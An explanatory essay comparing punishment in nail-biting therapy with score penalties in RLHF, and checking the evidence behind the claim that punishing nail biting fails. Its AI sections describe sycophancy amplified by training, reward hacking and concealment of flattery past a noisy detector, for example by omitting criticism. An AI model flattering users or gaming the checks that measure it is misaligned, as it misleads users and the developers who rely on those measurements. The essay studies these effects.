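# Does penalising an unwanted behaviour suppress it or shift it elsewhere? Punishment in habit therapy and penalties in AI training

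## What counts as punishment, a penalty and a shift in behaviour

In the psychology of learning, punishment is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows less frequent. Therapists have tried to use it against habits such as nail biting, with bitter polish, fines or shocks. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, do something broadly similar when they lower the scores of unwanted outputs during training, which should make those outputs less likely.

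In both habit therapy and AI training, people ask what happens to a behaviour after it is punished or penalised. It may stop, be replaced by another unwanted behaviour, or continue where nobody is looking. A popular claim is that punishing nail biting works no better than a placebo and can make the habit worse, and people have the same worry about penalising AI models. Checking this requires defining some terms, because the two fields use overlapping words for different things.

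### Punishment and the terms people confuse with it

Behaviour analysts, who study how consequences change behaviour, define punishment by its effect, whether or not it involves pain. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, a discussion of therapy for autistic people, gives the example of a driver who parks across two spaces and hears a passer-by call this inconsiderate. If the driver then parks that way less often, the remark presumably worked as a punishment. The definition also excludes things that most people would call punishment. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018) point out in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* that an unpleasant event too weak to suppress any behaviour is not a punisher.

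In the technical sense, then, "punishment does not work" is a contradiction, although an attempt at punishment can fail. For habits, such an attempt is called aversive treatment, meaning therapy that attaches something unpleasant to the habit. Counting how often the habit occurs shows whether a particular aversive treatment amounts to punishment.

The unpleasant consequence can be something added, such as a bitter taste, or something taken away, such as money in a fine. Psychologists call the second kind response cost or negative punishment, as in *Behavioral and Emotional Responding to Punishment in ADHD*.

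Negative reinforcement is close to the opposite of punishment, despite its name. Reinforcement makes a behaviour more frequent, and "negative" means that it does so by ending or preventing something unpleasant. Nail biting may be an example. *Update on Diagnosis and Management of Onychophagia and Onychotillomania* (Lee and Lipner, 2022), a review of nail biting and nail picking, describes people who feel tension build while they resist the urge, then relief once they bite. That relief would reinforce the biting. A scolding can also have an unintended effect through negative reinforcement. A boy whose father scolds him for biting his nails can avoid the scolding by not biting, or by biting in the bathroom. If biting in the bathroom works, he will do it more often.

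In extinction, the behaviour no longer produces its reward. An animal that used to get food for pressing a lever now gets none, whether it presses or not. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* stresses that a punished animal still gets food for pressing. It also gets a shock, but its original reason for pressing remains.

### One nail biter's week

Nora, an invented student, bites her nails about ten times a day. She paints them with a bitter polish, which is a mild form of aversive treatment. Lee and Lipner note that its success depends on reapplying the polish consistently. If she had instead promised her flatmate a coin for every bite, she would have been using response cost.

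On Tuesday Nora starts a log, recording her habit each time it occurs. This is called self-monitoring. In *Behavioral analysis guided intervention targeting triggers and urges in skin-picking disorder*, Kawahito, Murayama and colleagues (2026) treated a man who picked and bit around his nails. Straight after each episode he wrote down the time, the duration, the situation and the strength of the urge from 0 to 10. Keeping a log may itself change the habit, though the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Habit Reversal* (Twohig, Woods and colleagues, 2003) lists self-monitoring among the treatments that earlier research had found effective. In the small trial *Treating nailbiting*, however, the seven people who only monitored themselves showed no significant improvement. If Nora's count has dropped by the weekend, the polish, the log or both may be the reason.

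On Wednesday she sees a therapist for habit reversal, which Nathan Azrin and Ronald Nunn introduced in 1973. Twohig and colleagues fitted the procedure into a first session of one hour. To build awareness, Nora and the therapist first write a precise description of her biting and of what comes just before it, perhaps a fingertip running along a rough edge. The therapist acts out bites and warning signs until Nora spots 80 per cent of them, and then she has to catch her own at the same rate. Next she learns a competing response, a harmless action that replaces the habit. She gently clenches her fist for one minute whenever she bites or notices a warning sign. Finally she picks her flatmate as a support person, who will remind her when she forgets to clench her fist and praise her when she remembers.

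From Thursday she practises at home, and a week after the first session she returns for a half-hour review. Unlike the polish, none of this needs to be unpleasant. The more important difference here is that the therapist has chosen in advance what Nora's hands will do instead of going to her mouth, which nobody does when the polish is used alone.

### How a chatbot comes to flatter, and what a penalty does

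For any prompt, a language model gives each possible output a probability. When researchers describe a model this way, they call it a policy. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the weights based on what people prefer.

It begins with comparisons. Suppose a user sends a chatbot a short story and asks whether it is any good. The model produces two answers, one full of praise and one about the weak ending, and a human rater picks the better. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. This reward model gives each answer a single number. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ on prompt $x$ is

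$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean a chance of 50 per cent, a lead of one point means 73 per cent, and a lead of two points 88 per cent. Only differences count. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

The policy then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The changes have to be small, because a large change based on a noisy estimate can ruin the policy.

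AI training can teach a model to flatter if raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, because the reward model learns that preference and training can amplify it. The field's broader term is sycophancy, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define as a tendency to affirm what the user believes even when this conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment. To measure how often reward models favour agreement, they took prompts in which the user held a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Sycophancy can reach the public, as it did with an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*,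 2026).

A penalty is a lower training score given to a model's output. In its simplest form the developer subtracts a fixed amount:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(x,y)$$

Here $A$ is 1 when a detector flags the answer and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. Shapira and colleagues apply the penalty to agreement with a false belief; for the short story, the detector would flag unearned praise. Suppose the praising answer scores 2 and the frank one scores 1. A penalty of 1.5 lowers the praising answer's score to 0.5, so training now favours the frank one. A penalty of 0.3 lowers it only to 1.7, so training still favours the praising answer, but less strongly.

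The penalty then depends on a detector, and Shapira and colleagues concede that any practical one will be noisy, since users often imply their views and an answer can endorse a view through selective framing. A model trained against such a detector may learn to exploit its systematic errors. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026), for example, proposes a "Sycophancy Penalty" that compares the emotional tone of the answer with that of the user's message, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and subtracts 0.1 times whatever exceeds 0.3. A perfect match loses 0.07 points, but an answer that endorses an excited user's mistake in a flat tone may lose none.

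RLHF researchers also use "penalty" for an amount subtracted from the reward model's score that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Developers usually include it because a policy trained on the score alone may exploit the reward model's mistakes. This is a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high training score without doing what the developers wanted the score to measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form of this "KL penalty", named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The KL penalty discourages any drift from the starting model, whereas the penalties at issue here target a particular unwanted output.

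A penalty is defined by what the trainer does to the score, so it still counts as a penalty if it has no effect on the behaviour. This makes it comparable to aversive treatment in habit therapy rather than to punishment, which is defined by what happens to the behaviour afterwards.

### Four results behind one count

Suppose Nora bit her nails about ten times a day before she used the polish, and a month later she logs two bites a day. Suppose also that a developer's detector flags 40 of every 100 answers before the penalty and 5 of every 100 after it. At least three things could explain these drops.

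The behaviour may be suppressed, meaning that it becomes rarer, whether or not its cause is gone. In displacement, it becomes rarer but a different unwanted behaviour becomes more common. For example, Nora starts chewing the inside of her cheek, or the chatbot stops gushing over short stories and starts accepting users' false claims. In concealment, the behaviour continues in a form or setting that whoever applies the penalty does not detect. For example, Nora bites in bed and leaves it out of the log, or the chatbot flatters by omitting every criticism, which a detector built to find superlatives misses. Concealment in this sense does not have to be planned. Kawahito and colleagues' patient did try to hide his habit, but a chatbot's flattery counts as concealed whenever the detector misses it.

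In all three cases the log shows two and the detector five. The differences lie in columns that neither count fills in:

| Result | Penalised behaviour, as counted | Other unwanted behaviours | Penalised behaviour where the count does not reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Suppression | Falls | No rise | Falls |
| Displacement | Falls | Rise | Falls |
| Concealment | Falls | No rise | Continues |

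Real cases can mix these results, and a count can also fall for reasons unrelated to the penalty, which is why a comparison group without the penalty matters. The line between displacement and concealment also depends on how the behaviour is defined, so the investigator has to fix the definition before looking for either. Suppose Nora stops biting her nails and bites her cuticles instead. Lee and Lipner count biting the cuticle and the folds of skin around the nail as nail biting, so by their definition the habit has continued in a form that her log misses. Cohen (2022), in *Nail-Associated Body-Focused Repetitive Behaviors*, treats skin biting as a separate behaviour, so by that definition the change is displacement. The same problem arises with the chatbot. Shapira and colleagues list emotional validation, avoidance of pushback and excessive praise among the subtypes that some researchers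 include under sycophancy. A move from praise to validation is concealment if the developer set out to penalise sycophancy, but displacement if the target was praise.

Measuring other behaviours only helps if it starts before the penalty does. All three of Cohen's patients had more than one habit involving their nails or the skin around them, and none of those habits came from punishing another. If Nora chews her cheek in week four, that means little without a figure for week zero. A rise from the starting figure can also be misread. In *Instrumental aversion coding in the basolateral amygdala*, rats earned food on two levers, offered one at a time, and then received a foot shock for every tenth press on one of them. Over six sessions, they pressed that lever less and the safe lever more. Some of that increase could be recovery rather than a shift between levers. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel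 and colleagues explain that early in such training, shocks also produce a general fear that suppresses behaviour which never caused a shock, and that this fear then fades.

The safe lever also shows whether the suppression is specific to the punished behaviour. A chatbot that stops agreeing with anyone will pass a flattery test, so the developer needs to check that it still praises good stories and confirms true statements.

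The best measures of behaviour in unobserved settings do not depend on anyone watching. Twohig and colleagues measured each nail from cuticle to tip with a ruler and averaged all ten lengths, which reflect biting wherever it happens. The students who took the measurements knew which treatment each person had received, so the investigators also showed photographs of the hands to ten raters who did not know. Neither method would detect a shift from nail biting to cheek chewing.

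A chatbot leaves no such physical trace, so developers have to vary the situation instead. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) collects earlier findings on which variations matter. Models are more sycophantic when the user makes a statement rather than asks a question, and when the user sounds certain. In one experiment, challenging the model's answer with "Are you sure?" lowered performance in all ten models tested. If the penalty applied only to single polite questions, developers can't tell from a low count on those questions whether the model is still sycophantic in these other situations.

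Whether a behaviour returns after the penalty ends helps show whether its cause has gone. According to Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues, punished behaviour often returns quickly once the punishment stops, and it can also return when only the setting changes. Rats that learned to press a lever in one chamber and received shocks for it in another resumed pressing when they were put back in the first. In people, the urge is worth tracking separately, because it can fall less than the behaviour does. Over 20 weeks of treatment without punishment, the man in Kawahito and colleagues' report cut his picking and biting from 240 to 15 minutes a day (94 per cent), while his urge rating fell from 10 to 4 (60 per cent).

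When a model's training stops, the penalty stops too, but the weights stay as they are, so flattery does not gradually return with time as lever pressing can. It may return if the developer trains the model further on the uncorrected scores, which still give the praising answer 2 and the frank one 1.

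## The observational study behind the claim about nail biting

The popular claim is that punishing nail biting works no better than a placebo and can make the biting worse. Both parts trace back to one review article, *Nail Biting; Etiology, Consequences and Management* (Ghanizadeh, 2011). Its section on punishment consists of two sentences, which state that punishment is not effective against nail biting and that its effect is no greater than a placebo's. Ghanizadeh cites a single paper for the placebo comparison, *What is the function of nail biting* (Williams, Rose and Chisholm, 2007).

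A placebo in this field is a treatment that looks real to the patient but leaves out whatever is supposed to work. For example, patients might only talk with a therapist about their biting. An investigator testing whether punishment beats a placebo would have to punish some nail biters, give others the placebo, and compare their nails some weeks later. Williams and colleagues did none of this because they were asking a different question.

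### Four settings in a laboratory

Williams and colleagues wanted to know what sets nail biting off and what keeps it going. They recruited 40 undergraduates who said they bit their nails, and put each of them through four settings in a university psychology department. The settings imitated situations from everyday life, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the work an "analog assessment". The investigators randomised the order, so that tiredness or growing used to the room would not always affect the same setting, and they counted bites. Lee and Lipner give the averages:

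| Setting | What the student did | What the setting represents | Average number of bites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Sat without company | Boredom | 6.48 |
| Maths | Worked through 20 problems | Frustration | 3.15 |
| Conversation | Talked continuously about neutral topics | Attention, whether or not the student bites | 0.25 |
| Reprimand | Received a reprimand for biting | Attention that depends on biting | 0.20 |

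The students bit their nails most when they were bored or stuck on a problem, and hardly at all in the other two settings. Lee and Lipner call the study observational. That is slightly unfair, since the investigators arranged the settings, but the label fits here because nobody received a treatment and the investigators counted bites in each setting rather than measuring whether anyone's habit improved.

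The investigators randomised the order of the four settings. A reader could easily mistake the study for a treatment trial, because the abstract calls the settings "interventions" and mentions "randomised allocation", and both terms are common in reports of trials.

The words "not more than placebo" may have a more specific origin, although this is a guess. Someone who treated conversation as the placebo would compare 0.25 bites per student with 0.20 and conclude that the reprimand had added almost nothing. That comparison is worth little, because conversation had already removed 96 per cent of the biting and even an effective reprimand could hardly have done much better. All 40 students together bit about 259 times when alone, 10 times during conversation and 8 times in the reprimand setting. The statistical test that Lee and Lipner quote shows that the four settings differed from one another,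 but it doesn't specifically test the difference between conversation and reprimand.

Ghanizadeh describes the same paper correctly in two other passages of the review. According to one, nail biters do not bite during social interaction or when someone reprimands them. According to the other, undergraduates bite more when bored or frustrated than when socialising or being reprimanded. Neither passage fits well with the sentence about placebo.

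### Few bites under reprimand, but few reprimands

Biting was 97 per cent less frequent in the reprimand setting than when the students were alone, but this doesn't show that punishment works, because the students can't have received many reprimands. If the investigators reprimanded only actual bites, as their label "contingent attention" implies, then the 8 bites led to at most 8 reprimands. At least 32 of the 40 students never received one, so something other than being reprimanded in that setting kept them from biting.

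The presence of another person is the likelier explanation. In a later book chapter, *Nail Biting*, Williams cites the 2007 study alongside earlier work as evidence that people bite their nails less when someone else is present, not as a test of a treatment. It is unclear why presence has this effect. Psychologists have known since the late nineteenth century that people behave differently around others, and have proposed explanations based on arousal, attention and motivation. More recent research suggests that the effect depends on knowing that somebody is evaluating you. However, Williams reports that unpublished studies from his laboratory found no correlation between how much people care about making a good impression and how completely they stop biting around others, which one might expect if evaluation were the cause.

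Expecting a reprimand may have had an effect beyond that of having company. The study can't separate the two effects, because students in the conversation setting were also busy talking. A cleaner comparison would have been a setting in which someone sat quietly in the room and said nothing about the biting.

The bigger limitation is that the investigators counted bites only while students were in each setting, so we can't tell whether a student who had just been reprimanded bit less that evening, the same as usual, or more than usual. Randomising the order doesn't help, because some students sat alone before the reprimand setting and others after it, and the average of 6.48 combines them all. To find a lasting effect, the investigators would have had to count bites in the same setting before and after a period of reprimands, or measure nail length over several weeks.

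The results show that counting a habit only in front of the person who objects to it can be misleading. Someone who had seen these students only in the reprimand setting would have thought they barely bit their nails. To a parent, this would look like concealment, although nothing suggests that the students were hiding anything. They were bored when they were alone, so they bit their nails then.

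The same effect may help explain why parents keep punishing the habit. Lesinskiene, Pociute and colleagues (2021), in *Onychophagia as a clinical symptom*, cite earlier research in which 91 per cent of parents had punished their children for nail biting at least once, and 70.2 per cent thought punishment an effective way to break a habit. A parent who says "stop that" sees the punishment work when the child's hand comes down, but doesn't see what the child does in the bedroom over the next hour. This explanation is speculative, though it requires no effect beyond the one Williams and colleagues observed.

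### Whether children bite for attention

The other half of the popular claim is that punishment can make biting worse. Ghanizadeh says this twice without citing a study. The first time, in the introduction, Ghanizadeh writes that punishment and threats "may" increase biting. The second time, in the section on management, Ghanizadeh writes that parents, siblings and teachers should know that punishing, threatening or laughing at a child "can" increase it. The only support given is an explanation, also unsourced, that children bite to catch other people's attention.

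The idea had already appeared in Contemporary Pediatrics' *Behavior* (2001), an advice column for paediatricians, which discusses a boy who ground his teeth and picked his nails. The column recommended discouraging his parents from paying attention to the habits, since talking about them could "backfire". The idea also appears in the review, where Lee and Lipner advise against aversive treatment in younger children because it may provoke opposition and lead them to bite more for attention.

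Suppose a girl bites her nails because her father then looks up from his phone and tells her off. In the technical sense, he is reinforcing the biting, not punishing it. This would explain how attempted punishment could backfire, and it leads to a prediction that psychologists can test.

They check it with a functional analysis, which means changing what comes before and after a behaviour to find out what maintains it. To test for attention, the psychologist ignores the person until the behaviour occurs, then responds, often with a mild reprimand. A child who bites for attention should bite often in this setting, and less when given attention regardless of biting. A child who bites for the sensation, or to relieve boredom, should bite most when alone with nothing to do. A child who bites to get out of schoolwork should bite often when biting brings a break from a task.

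The four settings that Williams and colleagues used roughly follow this plan, and the reprimand setting is the test for attention. If the students had been biting their nails for attention, they should have done it more in that setting than during the conversation. They bit their nails least in the reprimand setting. The one paper on punishment cited in Ghanizadeh's review is therefore evidence against the review's explanation of why punishment backfires.

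An obvious weakness of the evidence is that the students were adults. An undergraduate has little reason to want a telling-off from a researcher, but a six-year-old with a busy parent might prefer a scolding to being ignored. The finding makes attention an unlikely cause of most nail biting among students, but it doesn't settle the question for young children, whom the warning is about.

Other functional work doesn't fill this gap. *Functional Analysis and Treatment of Nail Biting* (Dufrene, Wilson and Kazmerski, 2008) describes a brief functional analysis with one 24-year-old graduate student. Her biting varied across conditions, and the investigators adapted a simplified form of habit reversal to the pattern they found. Her nails then grew steadily, and she recorded less biting. The case supports the general idea that biting depends on circumstances, and that a therapist can use them to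 design treatment. But variation alone doesn't indicate that attention was the cause, and one adult's case is limited evidence about children.

*Evaluating the Effects of Matched and Unmatched Stimuli on Nail Biting* (Walker, 2014) is closer to what is needed. It describes work with three children and adolescents. The investigators first identified the conditions in which each participant was most likely to bite, then supplied things the participant liked, regardless of whether they were biting. Some of these items occupied the mouth, some the fingers, some both and some neither. All four types reduced biting.

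If the children had been biting only for a feeling in the mouth or fingers, the items that offered neither should have had little effect. The result fits better with the idea that children bite their nails when they have too little to do, which is also when the students did it. It doesn't rule out biting for attention, because a child who bites to be noticed might also stop when given a favourite toy. A direct test would compare how often children bite in sessions where an adult scolds them for each bite and in sessions where the adult ignores the biting.

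Punishment could also increase biting through the distress it causes, and the laboratory evidence fits this explanation rather better. Ghanizadeh writes that attacks on children who bite their nails add to their stress, frustration and anxiety. Frustration did lead the students to bite their nails, about three times on average during the maths problems. Scientific American describes a later experiment on people with body-focused repetitive behaviours, the investigators' term for habits of this kind. To cause stress, the researchers showed a film of a plane crash. To cause frustration, they set a difficult puzzle and said it was easy. They left people alone in a room to bore them, and showed a film of waves to relax them. People with the disorders engaged in their habits in every situation except the relaxing film.

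A scolding that leaves a child upset might therefore cause more biting later, even if it stops the biting at once, and a parent would see only that the biting stopped. This too is a hypothesis. Although the plane crash and the puzzle show that unpleasant states can bring on such habits, they don't show that a parent's scolding upsets a child enough to do so, or that it would cause more biting than it prevented.

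### The same review on bitter polish

Ghanizadeh discusses aversive stimuli separately from punishment and reaches a different conclusion about them, writing that painting a bitter substance on the nails "is effective", although less so than a competing response. Ghanizadeh cites *Treating nailbiting*, the small trial in which people who used a bitter substance grew longer nails. Twohig and colleagues had also counted punishment procedures, including bitter substances, as effective in earlier research.

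If bitter polish makes biting less frequent, it is a punishment in the technical sense, and the review's claim that punishment does not work contradicts its own report of one that does. By "punishment", Ghanizadeh probably means only the scolding and threats that children get from their families. That reading removes the contradiction, but the claim would then not cover the treatments that therapists and pharmacists offer.

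Another inconsistency is harder to explain by a difference in definitions. In the section on management, Ghanizadeh writes that many parents try coating the nails with something unpleasant and that this is "usually ineffective", again without citing a study. The claim may differ from the trial's results partly because they describe different people. The introduction mentions children whose parents had tried unpleasant coatings before a clinic saw them. Clinics will meet many such families, because a child who stopped biting after a week of bitter polish has no reason to come. Clinicians can therefore be accurate about their own patients and still underestimate how often the polish works at home. The volunteers in the trial were adults who wanted to stop, so their results may be too optimistic for a reluctant child.

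Ghanizadeh leaves all of these qualifications out of the review's abstract, writing only "Punishment is not effective" and not mentioning bitter substances. The review also could have based its comparison with placebo on evidence other than a study of undergraduates in four settings. The table of treatment trials in the chapter by Williams includes two, from 1976 and 1980, that compared aversive treatment with a placebo or an attention control, but Ghanizadeh cites neither.

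## Randomised trials of aversive treatment for nail biting

The two trials that Ghanizadeh left out are Vargas and Adesso (1976) and Davidson, Denney and Elliott (1980). The 1980 paper, "Suppression and substitution in the treatment of nail-biting", is the nearest thing to a direct test of the popular claim. Davidson had already described the trial at length in a University of Kansas thesis, *Positive and Negative Behavioral Approaches Used in the Treatment of Nail-Biting* (1977).

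### Burned dollar bills, manicures and a placebo

Davidson recruited 50 adults, aged 18 to 54, who bit their nails and said they wanted to stop. Each left a ten-dollar cheque, which Davidson would return if they finished the trial, whether or not their nails had grown. Davidson randomly assigned them to five groups of ten, so any differences between the groups at the start should have been due to chance. Participants in four of the groups came in once a week for four weeks and listened to instructions through headphones in private cubicles.

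The suppressive group learned a different way to suppress the habit each week. First they limited their biting to a particular time and place. Then they imagined the embarrassment of other people catching them at it. In the third week they practised criticising themselves, for example by repeating that it was childish to chew their nails. The fourth session introduced self-punishment. Each time they bit, they were to do something like burn a dollar bill, snap a rubber band against the wrist or tell a nearby stranger that they were a nail biter.

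The nail-care group learned things to do with their hands instead, including cuticle care, relaxation, finger exercises, hand massage and manicures. A third group received both packages. The placebo group heard facts about nail structure, nail diseases, how common nail biting is and what might cause it, none of which was meant to change the habit. The last group received no treatment during the trial.

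Davidson measured all ten of each participant's nails with a caliper before treatment, just after treatment and four months later. The people who took the later measurements did not know which group each participant was in. Because the groups started with different nail lengths, the table gives Davidson's adjusted averages, which estimate the results if all groups had started with the same length.

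| Group | Nail length after treatment (mm) | Nail length four months later (mm) | Damage to nails and cuticles four months later (lower is better) | Reported biting four months later (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nail care | 10.07 | 9.98 | 17.0 | 1.7 |
| Suppressive | 9.71 | 9.36 | 27.2 | 2.3 |
| Both | 9.93 | 9.80 | 21.2 | 2.1 |
| Placebo | 9.92 | 9.90 | 26.3 | 1.6 |
| No treatment | 8.56 | 8.61 | 39.5 | 2.6 |

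On the scale for reported biting, 1 means less than once a day, 2 means one to five times and 5 means more than 15 times.

Just after treatment, all four treated groups had significantly longer nails than the untreated group, and the four did not differ significantly from one another. The unadjusted gain in nail length was almost the same with the suppressive package as with the placebo. The suppressive group's nails grew by 1.37 millimetres, from 8.80 to 10.17, and the placebo group's grew by 1.39, from 7.35 to 8.74.

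This supports the placebo comparison far better than the paper Ghanizadeh cited for it. The suppressive package worked no better than the placebo, but both were followed by real improvement, while the untreated group's nails grew by less than a tenth of a millimetre. It is unclear why lessons about nail diseases helped as much as rubber bands and burned money.

### How much the four-month result can bear

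Four months later, the nail-care, combined and placebo groups still had significantly longer nails than the untreated group, but the suppressive group did not. Davidson took this as support for the view that suppression alone doesn't last because it puts nothing in the habit's place.

The evidence is less decisive than that, because with ten people in each group, only large differences could reach statistical significance. A rough calculation from the test statistics in the thesis suggests that two groups had to differ by about 0.9 millimetres per nail after treatment and about 1 millimetre at follow-up. The suppressive group's nails were 1.15 millimetres longer than the untreated group's after treatment but only 0.75 millimetres longer at follow-up, which was below the threshold. The other treated groups' nails were still 1.2 to 1.4 millimetres longer. Davidson found no significant change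 in nail length between the two measurements, either overall or in particular groups. The suppressive group's nails also still looked significantly less damaged than the untreated group's.

The comparison with the placebo is just as imprecise. At follow-up, the suppressive group's nails were 0.54 millimetres shorter than the placebo group's. By the same rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1.5 millimetres in favour of the placebo to about 0.5 millimetres in favour of suppression.

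Nail length is an imperfect measure of biting in this trial because trimming also shortens nails. Davidson told the treated groups at their first session not to cut their nails until the measurement after treatment. The untreated group did not attend that session, so some of them may have trimmed their nails as usual. After treatment, everyone was free to trim, so a person with short nails four months later may still have stopped biting. Trimming can't explain the damage ratings, though, because the raters looked for signs such as ragged edges and sore cuticles. Those ratings make it likely that treated people bit less than untreated ones.

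It is also unclear how much punishment the suppressive group experienced. They heard about self-punishment only in the last session, a week or two before Davidson measured their nails. Davidson advised them to try each technique at least once and then stick with whatever worked best, so a participant could have punished themselves only once, by burning a dollar bill. The result therefore applies to a mix of techniques that included punishment. Hoffman and Macri's earlier self-control programme has the same limitation. In *Self-control of chronic fingernail biting* (1974), they reported lasting gains in nail length from a combination of self-monitoring, self-punishment and self-reward, but could not establish how much each contributed.

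Davidson also suggested that the result was weaker because aversive techniques may encourage people to avoid thinking about their habit. Participants recorded how long they spent attending to their own or other people's nails. In the first week, the two groups that learned nail care reported 50 and 54 minutes, while the suppressive group reported 21. Four months later, the suppressive group rated their continuing involvement in the programme at 21 per cent on average, compared with 55 per cent in the nail-care group.

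The placebo group counts against this explanation. Its members reported only 25 minutes of attention in the first week and 31 per cent involvement at follow-up, yet their nails stayed almost as long as those of the nail-care group. The involvement ratings raise the simpler possibility that most of the suppressive group had stopped snapping rubber bands by follow-up. If so, the last measurement shows how they fared after giving up the treatment, and is weak evidence about people who keep using it.

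### Keeping a record as a rival explanation

Vargas and Adesso divided 61 people among three aversive treatments and an attention control, in which participants had contact with the investigators but received no active treatment. The aversive treatments were electric shock, a bitter substance and negative practice (deliberately performing the habit, often while telling oneself how ridiculous it looks). Some participants also recorded their own biting. According to Williams, those who kept a record did better than those who didn't, but the type of treatment made no significant difference, and even electric shock had no detectable advantage over the attention control.

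This points to a general difficulty with trials of punishment. Someone who has to snap a rubber band after every bite must first notice the bite, and many nail biters bite without noticing. If they then bite less, the cause may be the sting, the noticing, or both. Davidson's trial doesn't separate the two either. All the treated groups, including the placebo group, kept daily records of their attention to nails, but the untreated group kept none. The record-keeping may partly explain why the placebo group did so well.

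Other trials have produced conflicting results on how well self-monitoring works alone. In 1979, Ladouceur compared habit reversal, self-monitoring and combinations of the two with a waiting list. Ladouceur had judges check photographs for signs of biting, reasoning that nails can grow even while a person still bites them. All the treatments did better than waiting, and none did significantly better than another. By contrast, the small self-monitoring group in *Treating nailbiting* did not improve significantly.

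Williams also pooled nine comparisons of self-monitoring with other conditions, drawn from two trials. On average, the other conditions left people with nails about half a millimetre shorter than self-monitoring did, and the 95 per cent confidence interval just excluded zero. But two of the nine conditions were not treatments. In one, the investigators only measured people's nails, and in the other they had minimal contact with participants. Without those two, the pooled difference shrinks to 0.03 millimetres, with an interval from 0.63 shorter to 0.58 longer, so the fairer conclusion is that nobody has shown treatment to be better or worse than self-monitoring.

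Only one of the nine comparisons, from a trial of 40 people published by Adesso, Vargas and Siddall in 1979, involved anything aversive. One group of eight had a "negative incentive", presumably the loss of something such as money. Their nails averaged 5.6 millimetres, compared with 5.9 for people who only monitored themselves, 6.0 for people with a positive incentive and 4.3 for people with minimal contact. Williams's table records no significant difference between the groups. The averages don't suggest that the threat of a loss did harm, and they give no reason to prefer it to a reward or self-monitoring.

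### Bitter polish, and the people who stop using it

The best results for aversive treatment come from bitter substances. *Treating nailbiting* (Silber and Haynes, 1992) controls well for the effect of record-keeping, because all 21 participants monitored themselves. Seven also painted a bitter substance on their nails, and another seven instead made a competing response. After four weeks, both groups had significantly longer nails, but only the competing-response group had significantly less skin damage and felt significantly more in control of the habit.

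The bitter substance was on the nail, which might explain the result on skin damage. People who find their nails unpleasant might bite the surrounding skin instead, so their nails would grow but the skin would not heal. With seven people in the group, it is just as likely that the skin improved slightly and the trial was too small to show it.

Allen repeated the comparison in 1996 with 45 volunteers from the community. Everyone improved, including the people who only monitored themselves. Williams reports that the bitter substance did significantly better than self-monitoring, but the competing response did not. Allen nevertheless called the results "less encouraging than anticipated", and Williams considers it difficult to draw firm conclusions about bitter substances from the few trials available. Williams's table records random assignment for the two trials by Adesso and Vargas, but not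 for Allen's trial or for Silber and Haynes's.

Still, a bitter substance beat record-keeping in two trials, which is evidence against the blanket claim that punishment is ineffective. Those trials don't settle whether it beats a placebo. The natural placebo would be a tasteless polish that people apply just as often and believe in just as much, and none of these trials used one.

Koritzky and Yechiam's *On the value of non-removable reminders for behavior modification* (2011) came closest to that comparison. The participants were 80 students, most with severely bitten nails, who had all tried to stop before. Half were given a bitter polish to apply twice a day, which served as both a reminder and a punishment. The others wore vinyl bands on their wrists or ankles, which served only as a reminder and could not be removed without tearing. Both groups followed the same routine when they felt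 an urge to bite: hold still, think of the decision to stop, feel the band or the polish, and don't bite.

After six weeks, the polish had done better than the band among students who stayed in the programme, but about 26 per cent of the polish group had dropped out, compared with 12 per cent of the band group. When Koritzky and Yechiam included the dropouts, using each one's last recorded score, the difference between the treatments disappeared.

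The analysis that includes everyone is safer for comparing the treatments. Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, but they may become different if people leave for different reasons. If the students who were struggling most gave up on the polish, those who remained would have been the most likely to succeed with any treatment, and the polish would look more effective than it was. But this analysis assumes that no dropout improved. Koritzky and Yechiam defend the assumption by pointing out that these students had been biting for years and had failed to stop before.

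Even the students who stayed did not use the polish for long. Only 64 per cent said they had applied it as instructed at the beginning. On average they followed the instructions for just under two of the six weeks, and 17 per cent used no polish in the second half. The usual reasons were that they forgot or had already stopped biting. The polish can punish biting only while it is on the nail, so many of these students went unpunished for most of the programme.

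Nora, the invented student with the bitter polish, may want to know whether buying a bottle will help, allowing for the chance that she leaves it in a drawer. Someone who wants to know whether punishment suppresses biting needs evidence of what happens when the nails actually taste bitter. The trial is better evidence on the first question than the second, but it shows only how the polish compares with a band, because Koritzky and Yechiam had no untreated group. They had also announced a prize for the four students whose nails improved most, which may have helped both groups.

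Forty-two of the students returned five months later. Their nails were still much better than at the start, though somewhat worse than at the end of the programme, with almost no difference between the two groups. The students who had worn bands, and had not been punished, also partly relapsed, so the relapse does not show that punishment suppresses a habit only while it lasts.

### A placebo that did almost nothing

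Habit reversal has outperformed a placebo in a randomised trial, which aversive treatment has not. Twohig and colleagues randomly assigned 30 adults to two hours of either habit reversal or a placebo treatment. The therapists told the placebo group that talking about their habit might reveal unconscious causes, asked about its history, and had them write down their feelings about it every night. After treatment, nails in the habit reversal group were 22 per cent longer than at the start, compared with 3 per cent in the placebo group. Five months later, the figures were 19 per cent and zero.

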